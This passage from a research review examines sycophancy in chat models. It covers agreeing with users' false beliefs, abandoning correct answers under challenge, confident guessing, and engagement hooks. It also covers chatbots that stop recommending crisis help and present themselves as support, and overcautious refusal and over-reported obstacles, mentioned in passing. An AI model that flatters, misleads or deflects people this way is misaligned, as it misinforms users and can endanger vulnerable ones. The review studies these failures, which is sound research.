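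The warmth training taught the models only to imitate rewritten replies and used no human ratings as a reward, so warmth and accuracy can conflict even without a reward that favours agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human writing that warm people soften unpleasant truths. Alternatively, earlier preference training may have taught the models to put warmth first. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all five models had already been trained as chat models.

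The study also doesn't show that warmth must reduce accuracy. Simply asking three of the original models to be warmer led to smaller and less consistent losses. The training data contained few, if any, deliberate examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, and a model trained on those might do better.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* is closer to the flu example. In simulated consultations, some patients arrived with a wrong self-diagnosis. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 39 points lower with these patients, and 81% of its wrong diagnoses matched the patient's own, when a third would be expected by chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only 7 to 9 points. All six models tested are now old, and the stronger ones were less affected, so the figures for the weakest models are a poor guide to current chatbots.

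### Clinging to an answer and giving it up too easily

A model can look competent by standing by its answer and agreeable by accepting a correction, and it can do too much of both. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the two tendencies in the same experiment.

Researchers asked language models to choose between two latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice presented as coming from another language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could vary both its answer and its stated accuracy. They could also hide the model's first answer from the model, which isn't possible with human participants who remember what they chose.

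Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although it contained no new information about the city it was asked about. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model, so it seems to have favoured its own answers.

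But when an adviser disagreed, the model overreacted. Suppose it is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx 0.63$$

The model should therefore keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, the model's changes in confidence after contrary advice were on average 2.58 times as large as they should have been. A change that large would lower its confidence in this example to about 37%, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, the change was only about 10% too large.

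With only two options, the rule for switching is simple: the model should give up its answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma's behaviour with its first answer hidden was very different:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer, by Bayes' rule | Confidence at which Gemma kept its answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
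| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no influence. Yet the model usually deferred to such an adviser unless the model's confidence in its own answer was above about 77%.

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answer, so both biases operate at once. In the experiment, they partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, the model's confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Many individual decisions may still be bad, since a model can keep a wrong answer in one case and abandon a right one in another.

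Kumaran and colleagues don't think sycophancy fully explains this. They argue that a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it and should not cling to its own answers. They suggest that RLHF may have made the models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test models without RLHF. The advice also supposedly came from another model, not the user. Confidence made Gemma somewhat less likely to change its answer, which was not true of most models in Yao and colleagues' tests, where users raised the objections.

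### When users decline outside help

Caution and deference can conflict most seriously when someone discloses thoughts of suicide. The standard cautious response is to recommend calling a crisis line or talking to another person, but some people refuse. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studied how 17 chatbots responded to refusal in 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026.

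Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply. The simulated user then declined, up to ten times, with messages such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The researchers counted how many refusals a chatbot received before it stopped recommending help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

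Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (the correlation between persistence and this behavior was −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers and, after the user declined, replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals.

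Deference and the pressure to keep the conversation going seem to have combined here to outweigh caution. But the simulated user had asked to keep talking, so the chatbots may have offered to continue just because of that request. The correlation is also based on 17 chatbots from eight companies, and models from the same company tend to behave alike. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether training on ratings or usage data contributed to the result.

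More persistence is not always better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was standing in the way. Nepal and colleagues say it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

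In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. Developers may have been trying to avoid repetitive crisis messages, or the change may be a side effect of making models more accommodating, but the data can't show which. The researchers also tested the chatbots without the system prompts and extra safety measures that a consumer app may add, so people using those apps might get different replies.

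### Does agreement harm calibration?

Training a model to endorse what users believe might also make its confidence less reliable on other questions. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to produce this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The reward was 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. This is an extreme version of the rater's preference for agreement in the flu example.

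Sahoo then gave the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions to this version, the original model and a model trained on correct trivia answers, and compared their expected calibration error. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated by grouping answers by the model's confidence. If a model is 80% sure of a group of answers and gets 70% right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

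| Version | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The differences are tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.38 compared with the original and 0.41 compared with the version trained on correct answers), so despite its title, the paper doesn't show a collapse in calibration.

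The test doesn't rule out an effect either. Training lasted only 750 steps, and the original model already tended to resist the planted answers, correcting them in two of three sample prompts. The test also looked for a general loss of calibration on exam questions. A model could stay well calibrated on those and still become overconfident when a user states a belief, which is where sycophancy would matter most.

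### Pressures that reinforce each other

Developers can notice a conflict between two pressures because one score goes up as another goes down. Problems are harder to notice when both pressures favour the same answer, because every score can improve while the model gets worse.

Flattery and return visits are the clearest case of pressures that reinforce each other. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies more highly and were more willing to return to the chatbot. A developer who compared satisfaction ratings with retention might therefore find that they matched and take this as confirmation of quality. In the flu example, agreeing with the user similarly raises the score for both confidence and agreement, which can outweigh the penalty for the error.

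This helps explain why OpenAI's tests failed to stop the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argues that a model trained on several combined rewards will improve on whichever is easiest to satisfy. Pleasing a user is often easier than giving better advice, just as refusing was easier than helping for Anthropic's early models. The rule is too general to take literally, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but it fits both cases.

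Lambert doesn't think the update was an attempt to increase engagement. He reports that people who train model behaviour at several AI companies told him retention was nowhere near their main concern. But he thinks it's very hard to separate a better personality from traits that trap users in conversation. A company could therefore end up rewarding engagement while trying only to make its model more pleasant.

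### Overcorrection and the complaints about GPT-5

Users had complained about GPT-4o's flattery, but some then found GPT-5 "cold", as the Turkish news report *ChatGPT artık kullanıcılara iltifat etmeye başlayacak* (Can, 2026) describes. OpenAI responded by announcing a friendlier style that would include small compliments.

The complaints don't show that training against sycophancy caused GPT-5's colder tone, though people often describe it as an overcorrection. The complaints also came from people who cared enough to complain, some of whom may have been used to the older model. Despite its colder tone, GPT-5 may not have been less approving. By Cheng and colleagues' counts, it endorsed users about twice as often as GPT-4o on everyday advice, but they may not have tested the version that drew the complaints.

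Small compliments could be harmless if they changed only the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that developers should check whether they do, because the rewritten replies in that study were also meant to change only the tone. Anthropic's "wet blanket" finding is better evidence of overcorrection than the complaints about GPT-5, because the company measured a fall in sycophancy and a slight rise in discouraging replies in the same model.

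Simply penalising agreement can teach a model to contradict people who are right. In the scoring example, suppose a developer adds such a penalty by changing the first set of weights to (1, 1, −0.5), and a user correctly says that antivirals work best when taken early. Confirming this scores 1.5. Confidently denying it scores 1 if the rater notices the error, but 2 if the rater misses it, which is more than the correct answer scores.

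OpenAI has had to address complaints and risks on both sides. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a 3 October 2025 update intended to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts and says it reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. The company also published tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, a risk that a warmer style could increase.

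A year later, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, said OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong. Users disagree about whether the company has succeeded. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some called the chatbot as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. A single default style probably can't satisfy everyone, but how warm a user wants the chatbot to be shouldn't affect whether it corrects a factual mistake.

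### The six pairs

Researchers have run controlled experiments on some of the six possible pairs of pressures, but for the others they have only described what finished models do.

| Pair | Typical output | Best evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding error and appearing competent | A confident guess, or a vague answer in a confident tone | Kalai and colleagues' proof that accuracy scoring rewards guessing at any level of confidence | Strong for the incentive, weaker for its effect during training |
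| Avoiding error and being agreeable | Sympathy followed by agreement with a false belief | Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold training | Strong for the models tested, less certain for commercial products |
| Avoiding error and keeping the conversation going | An offer to keep talking in place of a referral | Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations | Strong for the behaviour, weak for its cause |
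| Appearing competent and being agreeable | A firm answer that the model drops too easily when challenged | Kumaran and colleagues' experiments with advice | Strong for multiple-choice questions, indirect for objections from users |
| Appearing competent and keeping the conversation going | An expert-sounding answer that withholds a useful detail | Huang and colleagues' counts of engagement hooks | Weak, because the counts cover many other kinds of hook |
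| Being agreeable and keeping the conversation going | Approval that makes the user want to return | Cheng and colleagues' experiments on approving replies | Strong for what people intend to do, weaker for what they actually do |

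## How much of the behaviour comes from human feedback

A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to do so from human ratings, its pretraining text or the example answers it imitated. It may also be following instructions given after training. Researchers can separate some of these causes by testing the same model after each stage of training.

### Sycophancy stage by stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Their developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every major stage, along with most of the training data.

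The researchers used three tests. The SycEval score is how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one after the user disputes it. On the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50%. The ELEPHANT score reflects how often a model protects the user's self-image.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final version |
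|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
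| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. The earlier stages had much larger effects. ELEPHANT scores rose by 27 to 35 points between pretraining and the end of SFT. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

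The 92% figure slightly overstates SFT's contribution, because only the part of an opinion-test score above 50% reflects sycophancy. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so by this measure SFT accounts for 83% of the later model's sycophancy.

The high SycEval scores of the pretrained models are also hard to interpret. A pretrained model has no chat format, so it received the conversation as plain text. When the user disputed an answer, this text ended with "Revised Answer:", which encourages the model to change its answer.

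The largest late increase came after preference training. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points during a final stage that Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On political questions, it rose from 75% to 93%. The cause is unclear, but raters' preference for agreement is an unlikely explanation, given that type of reward.

### Following a hint and giving up an answer

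Earlier studies disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic at all. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the influence of the user's claim outweighs the model's initial preference for that answer, so the count depends on the strength of both.

Suppose a pretrained model favours its own answer over the user's by 1 in log-odds, which is a 73% probability if only those two answers are considered. A claim by the user that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards the user's answer will change the model's answer. Suppose that after further training the model favours its own answer by 3, or 95%, and the same claim shifts the log-odds by 2. The model now keeps its answer, so a test that counted only changed answers would record an improvement, even though the claim influences the model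 more than before.

Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead and the movement separately. Every pretrained model they tested already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. This makes sense for a model that predicts text, since professors are usually right about their subjects. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites a study in which OLMo 2 began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

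However, pretrained models rarely gave up a stated answer when a user merely objected. Every later checkpoint did so more often than the pretrained model it came from, regardless of how firmly it had held the answer. Some of these checkpoints had completed only SFT, so this behaviour can also appear before preference training.

### Searching the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data taught the models to be sycophantic. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded each model's internal activity as it gave the answer the user would favour, and again as it gave the other answer. The average difference between the two recordings defines a "sycophancy direction".

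To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the models' activity while the models answered 20 new prompts. A language model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3. Random directions of the same strength had little effect.

The researchers then ran samples of the training data through each model and measured how far its activity pointed in the sycophancy direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same for SmolLM3. SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher for OLMo 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

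This evidence is only suggestive, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the highest-scoring examples aren't sycophantic. One is a maths problem about a farmer, Mr. Johnson, who weighs his cows to check a news report. High-scoring data often contained named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a pleasant tone. To establish a cause, the researchers would have to remove the high-scoring datasets, retrain the models and see whether sycophancy fell.

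Comparing the amount of data is also misleading because models learn differently in the two stages. In SFT an example's own score matters, while preference training depends mostly on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues found that chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones for all three models. The preference data therefore pushed the models towards the sycophancy direction, even though the behavioural tests often showed no increase in sycophancy.

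### Preference training without human raters

Yang and colleagues' results show less about human feedback than they seem to, because people didn't choose the preferred answers in most or all of these models' preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Tülu 3's pairs came from a process that used GPT as the judge. SmolLM3's data included those pairs and a version with answers from two Qwen3 models.

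OLMo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs that needed no judge, in addition to the pairs judged by GPT-4.1. In those 125,000, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. The researchers asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then challenged the answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly, which agrees with its SycEval result.

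The two tests probably differ because they apply different kinds of pressure. SycEval's rebuttals propose a specific wrong answer and often support it with invented evidence, and OLMo 3 already yielded to them 60% of the time after SFT. It yielded to simple challenges much less often at that stage, which left more room for an increase.

To test the cause directly, the researchers then trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs written by the two Qwen3 models, and it yielded 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

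Almost none of the training pairs showed a user disputing an answer, and the researchers found no open sycophancy in them. But Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give in when challenged, and OLMo 3 seems to have picked up this difference from their answers on unrelated subjects. In 15 further training runs with other pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

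Preference training can strongly raise or lower sycophancy even if no person prefers a sycophantic answer. Finding out whether human raters do prefer such answers requires data from people.

### What human raters chose

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's public dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers at a time.

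The researchers, mostly at Meta, built an automated grader that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. It first labels the user's claim as, for example, valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, then places the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It reports unwarranted agreement if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

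The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how often an answer containing unwarranted agreement was preferred to one without it.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Win rate of unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58% |
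| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 50% |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gaps were about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers were also less likely to contradict a user who was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery.

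Some of the gaps are more concerning. When users made mistaken claims about morality or other people, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism.

Even reasonable preference choices could teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. If most users in a dataset are right, the response that agrees will usually be the better one, and a reward model may learn to score agreement highly without learning to check the user's claim first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the data to test it.

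The exact figures depend on the grader. The overall gap was positive in all three datasets when two other language models graded the same answers. But on individual answers, any two of the three graders gave the same label for unwarranted agreement only 71 to 78% of the time.

### Automated judges and user profiles

Developers who replace human raters with a language model usually give it written criteria, known as a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant criteria can reward sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

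For each value, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasised it and once with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of rubric and 36.9% with the second, a difference of 2.95 points. The difference was positive for all 20 values. The average difference had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10, so longer training might have increased it further.

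The researchers picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly selected values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a badly worded rubric can cause the problem, but it doesn't show how often developers' rubrics cause it.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Many chatbots store information about a user and add it to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, such as a student who wants to build a college essay around an unsupported statistic. They tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the message.

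The profile raised unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Long conversations about the user's life raised the rate by about 2 points, while a conversation of similar length about science and mathematics lowered it slightly.

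The profile may have indicated to the models what the user hoped to hear. These invented users expressed their preferences more clearly than real people tend to, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. We also can't conclude from 6.97 and 2.95 that profiles matter more than rubrics, because the researchers chose how strong to make each and tested them on different models.

Developers decide whether a product stores profiles, and they can change or remove the profiles without retraining the model. But profiles can't explain sycophancy in tests that don't include them, and several of the 14 models agreed without good reason in more than 40% of cases without a profile.

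### Do these results contradict the amplification account?

Shapira and colleagues showed how training can turn a small preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe as weakly biased contain preferences roughly large enough for this to happen. In the simplified flu example, the rate of unwarranted agreement starts at 20% and β = 5. Given how often unwarranted agreement wins in each dataset, training would raise that rate to about 55% with Anthropic's data and 42% with Chatbot Arena's, but only to 21% with Community Alignment's.

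These figures are illustrations, because they assume pooled win rates apply to every prompt and every difference between answers. The answers in a pair may also differ in quality, especially in Chatbot Arena, where they usually come from different models. Still, a gap of a few points in the data doesn't imply a small effect after training.

Yang and colleagues measured behaviour and often found no increase in sycophancy, which is harder to reconcile with amplification. Increases on some prompts may have cancelled out decreases on others. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on only 30 to 40% of prompts. If, for example, sycophancy rose by 10 points on 35% of prompts and fell by 5 points on the rest, the average would rise by only about a quarter of a point.

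Some evidence supports this explanation. Shapira and colleagues saw opposite changes on the two groups of prompts when they selected answers with a reward model. Yang and colleagues' detailed results also contain large changes that the averages hide:

| Measure for OLMo 3 | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation of Reddit posters judged "in the wrong" | 74.0% | 87.6% |
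| Acceptance of those posters' framing | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Yielding to rebuttals in mathematics | 46.9% | 53.5% |
| Yielding to rebuttals in medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% |

After preference training, OLMo 3 comforted these posters more but also questioned their accounts more often. This doesn't prove that the predicted mechanism was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to identify the prompts where the preference data favoured agreement, then check whether sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

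Another possible explanation is that the SFT models inherited their sycophancy from models already trained on human preferences. Commercial chat models generated a sizable share of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also included material from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. If human ratings had made ChatGPT sycophantic, a model trained to imitate its answers could become sycophantic before its own preference training began.

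The OLMo 3 experiments make this plausible. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers made it more sycophantic, though less than half as much as preference training did. But nobody has traced the effect from human ratings through a commercial model to a new one, because the companies don't publish the necessary data.

Inheritance can't explain all of the behaviour, though. Yao and colleagues point out that Perez and colleagues found agreement with users' opinions in large pretrained models in 2022, before text from ChatGPT could have spread across the web. In that study, RLHF neither added to the behaviour nor removed it. More recent pretraining text probably contains many chatbot conversations, so even a newly pretrained model may show the effects of earlier human feedback.

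Commercial models may also differ from the small open ones because some learn from their own users. The best evidence for this is still the GPT-4o update of April 2025, whose sycophancy OpenAI partly attributed to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 can't show the effect of such data, because their preference training used pairs judged by other models. The large gap for mistaken moral claims in Chatbot Arena also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement most when they rate answers to their own questions. However, unwarranted agreement won slightly more often overall in Anthropic's data, which came from crowd workers.

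The stage-by-stage results show that sycophancy doesn't always begin with preference training, but human feedback could still have a large effect on particular prompts, in earlier models or in commercial products.

### Tracing the other three pressures

Research on **appearing competent** has mostly tracked how calibration changes during training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* summarises earlier findings that pretrained models' next-word probabilities are generally well calibrated, and that SFT and RLHF make calibration significantly worse. Kalai and colleagues showed that guessing begins in pretraining, but a well-calibrated model would assign its guesses a low probability.

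The training method can affect a model's calibration even when no people give ratings. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three ways of training the same chat model on identical data from benchmark tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation pushed confidence towards the extremes. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but mainly by making the model more accurate. SFT also repaired damage from the model's earlier reinforcement learning, so SFT doesn't always harm calibration.

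Results also depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason. After it had finished, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of models trained by two other methods.

However, a model's internal confidence is different from how confident it sounds. Wen and colleagues found that models' errors were more persuasive after RLHF than before, but they didn't test earlier stages of training. No published study seems to have tracked firm wording, jargon and length from pretraining to the finished model. Instructions given at the time of use also have some influence. For example, extra instructions in Codex made OpenAI's agents more likely to report obstacles.

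The closest stage-by-stage evidence on **avoiding error** comes from one part of ELEPHANT, which counts advice as indirect if it avoids clear guidance. On everyday questions, 37% to 59% of coherent replies from Yang and colleagues' pretrained models were indirect. After SFT, the rate was 87% to 90%, compared with 19% for people. Preference training then changed it by at most about four percentage points.

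On the Reddit posts, preference training had a larger effect. It raised indirectness by 18 points for OLMo 3 and 16 for Tülu 3, but lowered it by 4 for SmolLM3. Indirect advice can be appropriate when a model knows only one side of a dispute, so these figures don't measure only protective hedging. They suggest that models can learn a tentative style largely by imitation, and that preference training can strengthen it in some situations.

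Other forms of avoidance have different sources. For example, refusals on dangerous subjects come from company policy. No study comparing training stages seems to have separated these refusals from vague answers to harmless factual questions.

The causes of **keeping the conversation going** are the least clear. No published study seems to have counted engagement hooks at successive training checkpoints. Chai's researchers used their engagement reward to select finished replies rather than to train the chatbot, so their experiment doesn't fill this gap. The hooks that Huang and colleagues found when no system prompt was used could have come from example answers, raters who liked offers of more help, or usage data.

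In finished products, system prompts and release decisions can add to whatever a model learned in training. Researchers could study the training stages fairly cheaply by asking each published checkpoint of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 the same everyday questions and counting unnecessary offers and teasers. If the counts rose during supervised fine-tuning, imitation would be the likely cause. To find out whether live usage data increase the behaviour further, a company would have to train two versions of a model, one with those data and one without.

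## Training methods that separate the objectives

A developer can train a model out of a habit without knowing which stage of training produced it. Avoiding side effects is harder, because RLHF combines all the objectives into one score, and a change that weakens one pressure can easily strengthen another.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

The most direct correction penalizes answers that agree with a mistaken user, and Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty has to be. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. On prompts that convey a false belief, the score $r$ becomes $r-\lambda A$. On all other prompts, the score doesn't change.

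Subtracting $\lambda$ from an agreeing answer's score multiplies its weight $e^{\beta r}$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. Training leaves the rate of agreement unchanged when agreeing and correcting answers have the same average weight. If those averages are $m_1$ and $m_0$ before the correction, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is:

$$\lambda^{*}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

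In the simplified flu example, the right penalty equals the reward gap of 0.41 at any optimisation strength β. At β = 5, this penalty would keep the agreement rate at its starting value of 20%, whereas uncorrected training would raise it to 65.5%. When scores vary within each group, the right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example with a few brilliant corrections, it is 0.83 at β = 1 and zero at β = 5, because strong optimisation already favours those corrections.

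Shapira and colleagues proved that, among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting model, the one trained with an agreement penalty stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty subtracts the same amount of reward from every agreeing answer, so it doesn't affect which of two corrections earns more reward, and the model keeps what RLHF taught it about clarity or courtesy.

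The starting rate also stays the same, so a model that misled one user in five before RLHF would still do so afterwards. This is a limitation given how much sycophancy Yang and colleagues found before preference training. A developer could lower the rate by choosing a larger penalty. At β = 5, a penalty of about 0.72 would reduce agreement to 5%.

This all assumes the developer can tell which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. People often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one through its framing alone. Suppose a fifth of the agreeing answers to the flu question do this, for example by explaining how to take amoxicillin without claiming that it works on flu, and the detector misses them. These answers make up 4% of the starting model's answers. With β = 5 and a penalty of 0.41, they would rise to 24%, and agreement of both kinds would reach 37%, so most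 of the remaining agreement would be the kind that is harder to notice. A detector that wrongly flags prompts from users who are right teaches the model to contradict them.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment to support it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on about 400 labelled examples to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity. When trained only on opinion questions, the probe treated any agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions about film reviews, in which agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user had misjudged the review. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the original reward.

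For the main test, a chat model commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The researchers generated up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more comments made the selected comment depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward, and less under the corrected one. A second reward model reduced this sycophancy even without correction, and the probe reduced it further.

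The experiment shows that subtracting a sycophancy signal can work, but it tests the formula only loosely. An opinion about a poem isn't a false belief, and Papadatos and Freedman set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb. Best-of-N selection leaves the chat model unchanged, so the model could not learn to give sycophantic answers that the probe misses, as it might during reinforcement learning. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the "non-sycophantic" comments were neutral. A model trained against this probe might therefore learn to replace flattery with protective hedging, in the form of noncommittal reviews.

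### Changing the comparisons

Developers can also change the reward model's training data and keep the reward formula the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the reward models that had overvalued jargon, length and vagueness. They took human comparisons in which neither answer had a given trait and used GPT-4o to add the trait to the losing answer. The winning answer stayed the same, so the new pairs trained the reward model to prefer, for example, a plain answer over one full of jargon. They mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

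After retraining, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the version with more of a trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

The averages combine large gains with some losses. Conflict fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list-like structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. In the added pairs, the rejected response always has the trait, so a reward model can learn to penalize the trait everywhere, even where it helps. The models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did before retraining, and even less often afterward.

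Whether that is a failure depends on the developer's target, which might be less flattery than people chose in this test. The rise for sycophancy is also small for a test with about 100 pairs per trait. More importantly, these results are for reward models, and a chat model trained against them could still behave differently than we would expect from the scores.

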